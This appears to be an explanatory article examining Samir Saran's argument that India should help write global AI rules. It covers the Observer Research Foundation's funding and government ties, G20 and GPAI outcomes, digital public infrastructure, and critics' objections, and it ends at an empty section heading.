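# Samir Saran on India's role in global AI governance

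## Who is Samir Saran, and what are the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI?

Samir Saran is an Indian policy researcher and the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He works on global governance, climate and energy policy, technology and India's foreign policy, and he argues that India should help write the world's rules for artificial intelligence. The G20 is a forum of the largest economies. When India held its presidency in 2023, Saran chaired the secretariat of Think20 (T20), the group of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a smaller body through which governments and experts work on responsible AI. India also took a leading role there around the same time.

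Saran has a degree in electrical and electronics engineering from Manipal and a master's in media studies from the London School of Economics, and did his doctoral studies at the Global Sustainability Institute in Britain, according to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) profile *Samir Saran*. Before joining ORF he had a long career at Reliance Industries, one of India's largest conglomerates, though the only source for this is his page at a speakers' bureau, Engage4more. At ORF he oversees research and fundraising. He founded CyFy, a yearly conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, and curates the Raisina Dialogue, a much larger one on geopolitics. He has written five books and chairs the World Economic Forum's council on geopolitics, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Samir Saran*. In *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), Saran and his ORF colleague Anirban Sarma write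 about how digital technology is reshaping power and identity.

None of these is a government post. Saran advised and commented, but ministers and officials did the negotiating. The two roles are easy to confuse because ORF and India's foreign ministry work together so closely.

### ORF, the foreign ministry and Reliance

The Raisina Dialogue is the most visible link between the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) and India's Ministry of External Affairs. ORF hosts the conference every year "in partnership with" the ministry, according to ORF's *Raisina Dialogue 2025*. The ministry lends its name and its ability to bring people together, and ORF does much of the organising. The 2026 edition drew more than 3,000 people from 120 countries, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For the conference's tenth year, the ministry and ORF produced a book, *Raisina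 Chronicles*. Saran and S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, jointly signed its editors' note.

ORF's closeness to the ministry has drawn criticism. *Parent Entity* (2020), a report in the Indian magazine The Caravan, describes a 2017 exchange between its writer and the minister's son, Dhruva Jaishankar, who then worked at another think tank, Brookings India. The son said there was a "firewall" between his job and his family, and cited as proof that his father, then foreign secretary, had never spoken at a Brookings India event. Two years later the father was minister and the son had joined ORF to direct its new American initiative. In January 2020 the minister launched a book that Saran had co-written, and both Jaishankars spoke at Raisina that month. The Caravan gave no instance of the ministry dictating what ORF published, but objected that nobody was managing the conflict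 of interest any longer.

ORF publishes separate lists of its Indian and foreign contributions, quarter by quarter. For the year from April 2024 to March 2025, the two lists total about 554 million rupees, or roughly 6.6 million US dollars.

| Donor, April 2024 to March 2025 | Million rupees | Share of declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 225 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India | 85 | 15% |
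| Gates Foundation | 42 | 8% |
| US Department of State | 22 | 4% |
| Google, Microsoft and Facebook together | 17 | 3% |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs | 16 | 3% |

The ministry gave ORF more in the G20 year. In calendar 2023 it gave about 40 million rupees, roughly 18% of ORF's Indian contributions, compared with 112.5 million from Reliance. All of the ministry's money was for projects, while Reliance's was core funding and general grants, which help cover an institution's running costs.

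So ORF could survive losing the ministry's money, but losing Reliance would be much more serious. Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, watched over ORF as it developed in the early 1990s, and a chief executive from the Reliance Foundation is now a trustee and ORF's honorary treasurer. The Caravan argued that the Reliance connection also ties ORF to the government, because a corporation of that size "has every reason to curry favour" with it. ORF maintains that it is independent. The ministry's backing is harder to value than a grant. Without official support, Raisina would not attract presidents and prime ministers, and much of ORF's standing abroad comes from Raisina, so when Saran praises Indian diplomacy, he is praising a partner. The technology companies in the table also have a stake in how governments regulate AI, though they give small sums.

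### How the G20 decides, and where the think tanks come in

Finance ministers and central bankers started the G20 in 1999, and heads of government took it over during the financial crisis of 2008. Its members are nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. They account for 85% of world output and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*.

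In a review of its own workings, the G20 (2025) defined its informality as "the absence of a charter, treaty, or permanent secretariat". A different member holds the presidency each year and does the work a secretariat would do elsewhere, organising and chairing more than 100 meetings, according to *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). India held the presidency from December 2022 to November 2023.

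Officials in G20 working groups draft language on their subject, and ministers meet to approve it. If the ministers cannot agree, the chair issues a summary of the meeting instead of a joint text. Meanwhile, the sherpas, the senior advisers who negotiate for each head of government, bargain through the year over what the leaders will sign. Everything is decided by consensus, so any member can hold up a sentence. The country holding the presidency has real influence because it can choose the themes and write the first draft, but it cannot outvote anyone. The leaders' declaration has no force in international law, but it can shape later rules and norms, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, if governments choose to act on it.

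The T20 is outside this hierarchy. It is one of thirteen "engagement groups" through which business, labour, women's organisations and others try to influence the result. T20 India, the 2023 edition, described the group as an "idea bank". Researchers write policy briefs, and the T20 presents the recommendations to working groups, ministers and leaders, who can choose whether to use them. Sujan Chinoy, who headed a defence institute funded by India's defence ministry, chaired the core group. Saran was a member of the core group and chaired the secretariat, which ORF ran. At the start of the T20's year, Saran said its most important task was to generate bold ideas and build a research network, according to ERIA, an economic research institute for East and Southeast Asia.

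The year ended in Mysuru, where 210 experts from 35 countries met and Amitabh Kant launched the communiqué, according to T20 India's summit report. As India's sherpa, Kant was the one with a seat in the negotiations.

It is hard to tell how much a think-tank communiqué achieves, even when the G20 does what it recommends. T20 India's *Think20 India Communiqué* (2023) urged the G20 to admit the African Union "on a priority basis", and the leaders did so that September. But Prime Minister Narendra Modi had written to his fellow leaders to propose this in June, before the communiqué came out. The think tanks may have helped build support for the idea, or they may have followed the government's lead.

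The communiqué contains almost nothing about AI. The term "artificial intelligence" appears once, in the name of a Council of Europe committee. The digital chapter is about digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data on which governments and firms build services. T20 India wanted a G20 working group devoted to DPI, common minimum principles, and safeguards for privacy and data protection.

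A pension payment shows how DPI works. Suppose a widow in an Indian village qualifies for a small state pension. She has an Aadhaar number, a twelve-digit identity number that the Indian government links to her fingerprints and iris scans. She gives it to a bank, which checks her fingerprint against the Aadhaar database, opens an account without paper documents, and links the account to her number. Each month the pension department sends out a list of Aadhaar numbers and amounts. A central system looks up which bank holds the account linked to each number, and the money goes there directly, without a local official handling cash. She can withdraw it from a shopkeeper who acts as the bank's agent and has a fingerprint reader. If she has a phone, she can pay another shop through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks.

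No single company owns the whole chain, and any bank or payment app that meets the rules can connect to it. An AI service could connect too, such as a voice assistant that tells the widow in her own language whether the pension has arrived. The chain can also fail in ways that paper did not. If the scanner rejects her worn fingerprint, or her number is linked to the wrong account, she doesn't get the money.

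### What GPAI can and cannot do

GPAI is younger than the G20 and deals only with AI. Fourteen countries, including India, and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI "consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms, and our shared democratic values". They took those values from the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies.

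GPAI's founders intended it for projects. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), in force when India took on its leading role, membership creates no legally binding obligations, national defence is excluded, and the partnership concentrates on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Even a country that led it energetically could therefore produce mainly reports, datasets and tools rather than rules.

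Government representatives in the Global Partnership on AI sat on a Council, which met once a year at ministerial level and three times at working level. If anyone objected to a proposal, the Council decided by a two-thirds majority. Experts from universities, companies, unions and civil society sat in working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They served three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. A steering committee with six seats for government representatives and six for experts linked the two groups.

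Three member governments led the Council at a time, in staggered one-year terms as incoming, lead and outgoing chair. The lead chair ran the meetings and normally hosted the annual summit, while the incoming chair proposed themes for the following year's expert work. India entered this rotation as incoming chair in November 2022. Prateek Tripathi, a colleague of Saran's at the Observer Research Foundation, wrote in 2023 that India had "assumed the chair", which slightly simplifies the sequence by leaving out the distinction between incoming and lead chair.

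Tripathi was more concerned about which countries were members. Of the 29 members at the time, he counted four (Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal) from the Global South, the developing and emerging countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. He left out Mexico, a founding member, but including it would still leave the Global South a small minority.

GPAI joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Much of its growth came from Europe. Senegal is still the only African member, and China does not belong. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, pay 20,000 euros a year and show that they can nominate qualified experts. The terms that GPAI (2024) set for the merger put all members on an equal footing, but they also require all members to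 agree before another country can join, where a two-thirds vote used to be enough. Any one member can now block a new one, which makes it harder for a government to bring in more of the Global South.

### "AI for all" and the Bletchley Park summit

India brought the slogan "AI for All" to both the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, but had adopted it before leading either. It was the motto of the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, published in 2018. NITI Aayog chose five fields in which AI might meet social needs in India: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. India had too few doctors and teachers for its population, and software might help the ones it had serve more people. NITI Aayog also proposed that India become an "AI garage" for other developing economies, where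 engineers would build cheap tools for Indian conditions that countries with similar problems could also use.

That second idea made the phrase usable outside India. By 2023 Tripathi was treating "AI for All" as a foreign policy position, evidence that India did not want the economically advanced nations to shape AI governance alone. The government uses the phrase similarly, to describe policy that prioritizes wide access to AI and its benefits.

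The best-known statement of the other approach came the same year, at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain announced an institute to test advanced models, and several leading companies agreed to let governments examine new systems before release.

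This safety-first framing starts from preventing severe harm by the most capable systems. Officials who adopt it want to know which model is the most dangerous and who has tested it, while those who start from "AI for all" worry about the district hospital that has no AI, or has one that does not understand the patients' language. The two framings lead to different spending and different guest lists, since a handful of companies build frontier models while nearly every country has hospitals without them.

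They are compatible, and governments have treated them that way. The Bletchley signatories also endorsed helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. India signed, represented at the summit by Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for electronics and information technology.

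## Why does Saran think India should help write the rules for AI?

At Bletchley Park, India signed a declaration on a subject that Britain had chosen. Samir Saran wants India involved earlier, when governments decide what the rules should cover. His case, made in several pieces between 2023 and 2025, often with co-authors, is roughly that a few powerful countries build and regulate AI, while developing countries supply data and take the rules they get. He argues that India is too big for the rule-makers to ignore. He also thinks it has something to offer, because it has found a cheap way to build public digital systems and other developing countries want to learn how.

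### Who builds AI and who supplies the data

*Moving Horizons*, a report for ORF by Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024), describes a lopsided AI economy. The United States and China do most of the innovating. The European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, leads on regulation, and its rules reach companies outside Europe. The developing world mostly provides data, and most of the revenue goes elsewhere.

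Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru makes software that ranks job applicants. It trains the software on Indian CVs and rents computing power from an American cloud company. To sell to an employer in Germany, it must meet the EU's requirements for recruitment software, on which the Indian government had no vote. Saran and colleagues think developing countries lose out both by supplying data as a raw material and by being subject to rules that make it harder for them to compete. They add that technology companies discuss regulation with officials in capitals such as Brussels and ignore other governments, which leaves those governments even less prepared.

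The report also explains why the gap tends to widen. The companies that ran the big online platforms collected enormous amounts of user data and now own much of the computing power. A newcomer needs both, so it ends up renting servers from the firms it hopes to compete with. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, cost more than most newcomers can raise. In 2024 the three authors saw "green shoots" in open-source models and local investment, but they doubted whether these were growing fast enough.

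The sums have since become much larger. Corporate investment in AI reached 581.7 billion dollars worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before, according to the Observer Research Foundation (2026). Saran's colleagues there found that research and computing power were concentrating in a few places while everyday use spread across the Global South. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, has about 1.25 billion dollars to spend over five years, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). That is about 0.2 percent of corporate investment worldwide in 2025 alone. The comparison leaves out private investment in India, but adding even a generous estimate of it would make little difference. In October 2026 Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam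 AI, warned that India could become a "digital colony", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026).

The description is largely accurate, but it doesn't explain why anyone should listen to India in particular, since Kenya or Indonesia could make the same complaint.

### What India's size is worth

Saran thinks India should help write the rules for AI partly because of its size. He and Manuel Muñiz, the provost of IE University in Spain, make this argument in a short passage of *AI, democracy and the global order* (Muñiz and Saran, 2023), an essay mostly about AI's dangers and the treaties that might contain them. They expect India's economy to be the world's third largest by 2028, and they argue that the way India regulates and supports AI "will determine how billions of people use it". They want the United States and the EU to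 accommodate India's economic and cultural circumstances, and warn that the alternative is "an AI-generated free for all".

India has nearly 1.5 billion people and about 954 million internet subscribers, a government figure that Vipra cites in *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025). For its choices to affect "billions", they would have to affect people in other countries too. This could happen if other governments copy Indian rules, or if companies build products to Indian requirements and then sell the same products elsewhere. The EU gets much of its influence the second way, because companies must follow its rules to sell to European customers.

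India has the customers too, but it has been much more hesitant to set conditions. Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, describes how official positions have shifted. In April 2023 the technology ministry told parliament that it did not plan to regulate AI. In July the telecoms regulator said India urgently needed a regulatory framework. In March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory, with no legal force, telling large technology firms to get permission before releasing AI models. It dropped the demand fifteen days later after criticism. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government said India does not need a separate AI law for now.

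The Indian government can regulate strictly when it wants to. In February 2026 it ordered platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video that seem real, and gave them three hours to block unlawful material after an order from a court or the government. Foreign platforms have to comply if they want Indian users. But the government has used this power mainly on what people post, and has left the safety and fairness of AI models largely to voluntary measures. Muñiz and Saran ask the West to accommodate India's approach, but India is still deciding what that is, which makes it hard to accommodate.

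Indian officials make a similar appeal. In September 2026 Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States, told technology leaders in Seattle not to assume they could simply replicate American models in India, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). He said AI would spread there only if it brought practical benefits to ordinary people and businesses. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argues that a delay would let outsiders decide what counts as safe AI in developing countries and leave India stuck with the result, a point the 2023 essay leaves out. On that view, India needs people who can test the models as well as a big market.

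### Can India export its digital model to AI?

Saran also thinks India has a method that others want. In an interview, Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran* (2025), he says India is on course to become the first true "development superpower". He means a large country whose role abroad is to solve everyday problems such as hunger, poor health care and dirty energy, rather than to project military force or dominate science. He says "India's most important export" is a model in which the state builds infrastructure, sets rules and pays targeted subsidies, and private firms then find ways to serve poor customers at a profit.

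The digital version has two tiers. The bottom tier is the India Stack, the publicly owned infrastructure that delivers the widow's pension. Private companies compete on top of it with products such as the payment app on her phone. Saran adds that India seeks no overseas bases or colonies and pushes no ideology, so countries wary of both American dominance and Chinese expansion can work with it.

He says almost nothing about AI in that interview, except that its data centres use a lot of energy. He makes the connection in *GeoTechnoGraphy*, his 2025 book with Anirban Sarma. According to *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review in the Brazilian CEBRI-Journal, Saran and Sarma present India's digital public infrastructure as a successful way to resist the large technology companies. A shared public base lets private firms compete on fair terms and gives the Global South more access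 to technology that the North dominates. *Navigating the Nexus*, a review by Doszpodné Polgár (2026), reports that the book describes the Global North as dominant both in setting the rules and in using AI, and that it calls for international laws that can bind sovereign states.

The Brazilian review objects that governments funded the research and created the conditions that allowed the big technology companies to become strong, so the contest is partly between states. If American companies lead because the American state backed them for decades, a well-designed public platform in India will not close the gap by itself.

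Payments are also an easier case than AI. The difficult part of India's instant payment system was getting banks to connect under common rules, and India had authority over its own banks. In AI, the difficult parts are advanced chips and foundation models, and a few foreign firms control most of the supply. According to Vipra, India lacks the know-how to design or produce advanced graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most large models. The government subsidises chip design and manufacturing, but the schemes have disappointed, partly because foreign producers are reluctant to hand over their technology. The government has had more success in providing access to chips. By early 2025 it was about to open a portal through which businesses, non-profits and public bodies could use 18,000 graphics processing units at a subsidised price.

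An Indian public tier for AI would therefore depend on hardware, and often on models, that others could withdraw, unlike a payment system that India owns. In December 2025 Saran was one of four speakers at a discussion in California that ORF organised with Carnegie India, another think tank. ORF America's summary recommends guarantees that models will stay available to countries in the Global South "despite geopolitical shifts". It also recommends local copies of the models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work.

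Saran's colleagues Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) give the best reply in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. They argue that each layer of India's digital infrastructure produces orderly data that AI developers need, and that small firms with access to it could compete with established ones. Indian developers already use AI to catch payment fraud and have added voice tools to identity services. The report concludes that India should deploy AI at home on a huge scale and export what works, instead of entering a race "it need not win" to build the most advanced models. Rudra Chaudhuri, an ORF vice president, similarly predicted in December 2026 that India would become a global model for large-scale adoption, according to Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026).

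This argument is convincing for services. The widow's voice assistant has to understand her dialect but does not need the world's most capable model, and an Indian firm may be better placed than an American one to build it. But the argument supports India's claim to help write rules for the most capable models much less strongly. Writing good rules requires knowing how those models behave, and India would have to get most of that knowledge from the companies that build them or from testers abroad.

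The data could also flow out again. Yadav and co-authors want strict consent rules so that the Global South does not remain just a supplier of data.

India's 2023 data protection law leaves a large gap because it does not cover personal data that people have made public. Vipra points out that companies can train models on such data without the law's protections. India could therefore limit some of the loss of data that Saran and his co-authors complained about in 2024.

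### Does Saran call India a bridge?

In September 2025 Saran wrote the foreword to Kuehn and Nandi's *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (2025), a collection from a fellowship programme for ten professionals from each country. The two nations, he wrote, "must not simply keep pace with innovation; they must define its course". The emphasis was different in the 2024 report, which Anulekha Nandi co-wrote and which counted the United States among the countries that profit from other people's data. The contrast is sharper in the collection's introduction, where Kuehn and Nandi write that America brings technology and capital to the partnership, while India brings talent and "immense data resources". The two positions can be compatible if India bargains over its data instead of giving it away, but Saran mentions no terms in his short foreword.

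Saran had named Brazil as another partner in November 2023, in the last days of India's G20 presidency. In CEBRI-Journal's *Brazil and India have a stake and voice, by rights, not indulgence* (2023), he praised the two countries' collaboration "on behalf of the Global South". He argued that India had earned legitimacy by holding two conferences to hear what developing countries wanted and bringing their concerns to the G20.

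These texts describe what others call a bridge power, a country that can carry proposals between richer and poorer states because both trust it enough to negotiate. The term describes Saran's position, though he does not call India a bridge in the 2023 essay, the 2025 foreword or either interview. Many people around him do. An Indian minister called India a bridge between the Global North and South in The Week's *How India is acting as guiding force in G20* (2023), and Dhruva Jaishankar wrote "How India can act as a global bridge" for the Observer Research Foundation in 2020. The California discussion had "A North-South Bridge" in its title, and Kuehn and Nandi describe their fellowship as a bridge between India and the United States.

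### Can India speak for other countries?

To act as a bridge, India would have to suit the countries on both sides, and developing countries want different things from AI. India is one of the largest markets for AI companies outside the United States, so it can bargain over access to its users. A small country with few paying customers can't, and it doesn't automatically benefit when India gets a better deal. India may even compete with other developing countries for data centres, since it has offered foreign cloud companies a tax break until 2047 if they use Indian ones.

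Brazil is a useful test because Saran named it as a partner. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, a commentary on the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, argues that the declaration fell far short of what the major developing digital markets needed. It adds that India was tilting towards the United States, and that Brazil signed a text despite the reservations of its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. This is one critic's view, but it shows how a close partnership with Washington can weaken other countries' trust in India.

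Saran's best defence is that India consulted other countries and helped the African Union get its own seat at the G20. A government can put forward a proposal without claiming to represent everyone who might benefit. The African Union's seat also means African governments can now speak for themselves there, so they need India less as a spokesman.

### Is India strong enough, and democratic enough?

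Constantino Xavier, a researcher at the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi, wants India to lead but doubts that it can do so alone. His *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that India cannot sustain a democratic technology order by itself, "arguably not even within the Global South". He argues that India needs American money and institutions, but he thinks President Donald Trump is unlikely to share its priorities. He also notes that India has often resisted UN-centred technology rules and has at times sided with China and Russia. This record is a problem for *GeoTechnoGraphy* because the enforceable international law it calls for would need India's support.

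Saran can answer that he never asked India to act alone. He has named the United States and Brazil as partners, and Yadav and colleagues propose a coalition of middle powers that would also include Australia, Japan and South Africa. But that coalition has yet to form, and Shah (2026), in *India's middle-power dilemma*, expects India's move towards a middle-power coalition for a rules-based order to be "slow at best".

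Vipra is more critical of what India does at home. She finds its AI policy reactive and fragmented, with much of it prompted by the government's political concerns, such as what chatbots say about certain politicians. India ranks second in the world for AI talent, but many of its scientists prefer to work in the United States, and its training programmes mostly teach methods developed in other countries. India has no general law on decisions made by algorithms. Delivery drivers and other gig workers have protested because platforms block their accounts arbitrarily and rate them using opaque systems.

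Vipra gives the best reply in the same article. She thinks India has handled computing power well, adapting its policy to conditions. She also thinks other countries could use some of its ideas, such as "consent managers", intermediaries through which people can see who holds their data and withdraw permission. India's central bank requires firms to store payment data in the country, which could give the government bargaining power. These are respectable examples, but they support India's claim to contribute ideas more than its claim to lead.

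The most serious objection comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington research group, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a New Delhi digital-rights organisation. They argue that India is expanding AI while its democracy erodes under the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. One of their examples is a tool that the state of Maharashtra is developing to flag suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by the way they speak. The state's chief minister put its accuracy at 60%. Linguists doubt such a tool can work at all, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. The groups also cite research on a rural jobs scheme, which found that compulsory checks using Aadhaar, part of the model Saran wants to export, had shut some workers out.

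Internet shutdowns are another weak point because they cut people off from AI services delivered through their phones. Indian authorities ordered 116 shutdowns in 2023, compared with 37 in Myanmar, the next highest, according to figures Vipra cites from the campaign group Access Now.

Xavier offers the best answer to the charge of backsliding. He argues that, whatever is happening to Indian democracy as a whole, India still makes technology policy much more like other democracies than like China or Russia. In 2017 the Supreme Court overruled the government and declared privacy a fundamental right, which affected the design of Aadhaar. The data protection law took nearly six years of consultation and parliamentary discussion. But Xavier is defending how India makes rules, and the complaints are largely about how its police and officials use technology. He himself lists the shutdowns and the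 government's access to data as unresolved problems. Saran cannot easily set the matter aside either, because his 2025 foreword bases the American partnership on both countries being democracies.

### What is a bridge worth if the US and China talk directly?

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to the news site Axios. The two countries that Saran and his co-authors had named as the centres of innovation could now discuss AI there without India. Xavier calls a grand bargain between them on technology New Delhi's "worst nightmare". The dialogue is far from such a bargain, but it could lead to one.

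Saran's argument fits a role for India as an intermediary between richer and poorer countries. Dialogue between the United States and China leaves less need for India to carry messages between them, but it does not fill this role. American and Chinese officials have obvious reasons to discuss accidents and military risks, but much less reason to discuss whether a clinic in Malawi can afford a model or whether a supplier can cut off its access. India could press for the access guarantees that came up in California, and its large market gives it a better chance of being heard than most developing countries have.

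The danger is that the United States and China agree on rules that affect everyone, such as limits on which models companies may release openly. India would then be in the position Saran described in 2024, receiving rules that others had written, but now from Washington and Beijing as well as Brussels. India could object through its technology partnership with the United States. It also belongs to groups such as BRICS with China, though the two countries' interests often differ there. Smaller countries have even less access to Washington or Beijing, so they might find India more useful than before, provided they believe it will pass on their requests along with its own.

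## What did India achieve on AI through the G20, the Global Partnership and the 2026 summit?

India has already had three chances to do what Saran wants. It held the G20 presidency in 2023, led the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2024 and hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each time, governments agreed on a text about AI, but little changed afterwards. India's firmest result in the G20 was on digital public infrastructure (DPI), not AI.

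### The AI paragraph in the 2023 G20 declaration

In New Delhi, the leaders of the G20 (2023) adopted a declaration with one paragraph on AI, followed by three short commitments. They wrote that AI "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy" and that they want to use it for the public good while protecting people's rights and safety. On risks, they listed eleven subjects that "must be addressed", including human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, bias, data protection and, oddly, regulation. They did not specify who must address these subjects or by when.

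The leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that maximises the benefits of AI and takes the risks into account. Almost any AI policy fits that description, so both the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act, and governments with no plans for an AI law could accept it. The leaders also reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. They said they would try to share information on how they use AI, and would promote responsible AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They agreed to hold "further discussions on international governance for AI", but did not choose a forum or set a deadline.

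Most of this was not new. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* by the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group (Raina and Batra 2024) traces the G20's AI language back to 2018. Leaders endorsed the principles in 2019, promised more discussion in 2020 and turned to the needs of small firms in 2021. The report's account of the earlier summits does not include the call for talks on international governance or the "pro-innovation" wording, so these were probably India's main additions.

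On paper, the G20 fully kept its promise about talks. Raina and Batra checked whether members promoted cooperation on AI and advanced talks on governing it between September 2023 and October 2024. Members got +1 for doing both, 0 for only promoting cooperation, and −1 for doing neither. All twenty members they assessed got +1, for an average of 100%.

The standard for compliance was low, though. A verbal affirmation could count as action, and so could support for an existing effort. Argentina's evidence includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and a UN resolution that every other G20 country could also cite because the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia scored as highly as Japan. The scores cover only that one promise, and they don't show that anyone acted because of what the leaders had signed in New Delhi.

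Amitabh Kant, India's sherpa, celebrated complete consensus on the declaration. On AI, consensus "proved elusive", according to the German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Summit*, because the leaders recommitted to the 2019 principles and to more talks but went no further. Both descriptions are accurate, since everyone could sign a text that committed them to so little. The declaration left out the more ambitious ideas from leaders' own speeches. Modi called for a framework for "responsible human-centric AI governance", and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted an expert body modelled on the UN's climate panel.

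### Why did India get more on DPI?

In April 2023 officials expected the G20 to produce, at best, a loosely worded paragraph on DPI, according to Chaudhuri's *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023). Many negotiators struggled to understand the idea. India co-chaired four G20 digital working group meetings and held dozens of bilateral meetings around them. It also got language on DPI into joint statements with the United States, the EU and France, so officials in those governments were already working on similar wording. Visiting ministers bought fruit and vegetables on Indian streets by scanning a code. By June, nineteen of the twenty negotiating teams were close to agreement, and on 19 August the ministers approved a definition of DPI and a framework for building and governing it. Chaudhuri considers this the first time a multilateral group had done so.

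India accepted heavily hedged wording to get the agreement. The framework is "voluntary and suggested", and it covers proprietary software as well as open-source, since many members wanted to protect their companies' interests. In September the leaders welcomed the framework and India's plan for an online repository of DPI tools. They only took note of the One Future Alliance, India's proposal for training and funding poorer countries that want to build DPI, and in diplomatic language taking note does not imply approval. The G20 had agreed on a definition of DPI without settling who would pay for it in countries that could not afford it.

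Some complain that nobody can enforce the framework, but Chaudhuri replies that DPI needed recognition and a shared vocabulary more than enforcement. He is hardly neutral, since at the time he ran Carnegie India, which hosts a technology conference with the foreign ministry, and he is now a vice president at the Observer Research Foundation. But he is right that India made a lot of progress on DPI in seven months. It had a working system to show, and few other governments had a rival plan. On AI, by contrast, Japan was already leading G7 talks on rules, and other leaders had their own proposals.

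India continued to link AI with digital public infrastructure (DPI) after its G20 presidency. In November 2024 it issued a joint statement with Brazil and South Africa, the next two hosts, on DPI, AI and data for governance. The three governments presented AI as a way to make DPI more useful, which is close to India's approach at home. South Africa set up a task force on AI and data governance for its 2025 presidency.

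The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has little interest in the governance talks that leaders promised in 2023. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI at the New Delhi summit in February. He urged countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology.

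### When did India lead the Global Partnership?

India was elected council chair of GPAI in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, ahead of Canada and the United States, according to The Weekend Leader's *India to take over as chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some sources date India's leadership of GPAI from that election, but Japan was lead chair for the following year. The government's schedule, in Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, lists India as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025, so India was only preparing to lead GPAI during its G20 presidency.

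New Delhi hosted the partnership's summit in December 2023, just before India took over as chair. Ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) on 13 December. All 29 members backed it, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior technology minister, said the declaration sought to make AI and its benefits available to every country, including those of the Global South. The ministers also promised to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity".

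Twelve weeks later, GPAI's executive council had to decide what that identity would be. It could keep the existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. On 7 March 2024 it chose the joint partnership, according to the merger terms GPAI published. Members wanted to keep the brand and make participation more inclusive. India announced the result at a meeting in New Delhi that July.

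Indian officials welcomed the agreement. In the official report on the July meeting that GPAI carries, the technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the agreement "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". The report also credits India with giving the Global South a voice. It gives the host's view, since India's technology ministry organised the meeting, which also promoted the government's IndiaAI Mission.

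### Did the merger bring in poorer countries?

The merger brought no low-income countries into the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). According to the OECD, the merged partnership had 44 member countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Those six already belonged to GPAI, so every newcomer was an OECD member, including Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The next two countries to join, in February 2026, were Malta and Saudi Arabia.

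This falls well short of what ministers had promised. In the New Delhi declaration of July 2024, GPAI (2024) reaffirmed its commitment to a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". The OECD (2024) also said that the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. The merger did give India a larger group in which to argue its case. But India led the partnership only briefly. Serbia and Slovakia were co-chairs when ministers met in Belgrade that December, according to the declaration from that meeting (GPAI, 2024).

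Prateek Tripathi of Saran's Observer Research Foundation had hoped for much more. In a 2023 assessment for the foundation, he wrote that India should use the GPAI chair to lead the way to a binding agreement on AI, like those on space and nuclear technology. This was never realistic, because GPAI's terms ruled out legally binding obligations. He also wanted GPAI to study whether automation would draw investment away from poor countries with large workforces, which was the kind of research GPAI was meant to do.

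### What did governments sign in February 2026?

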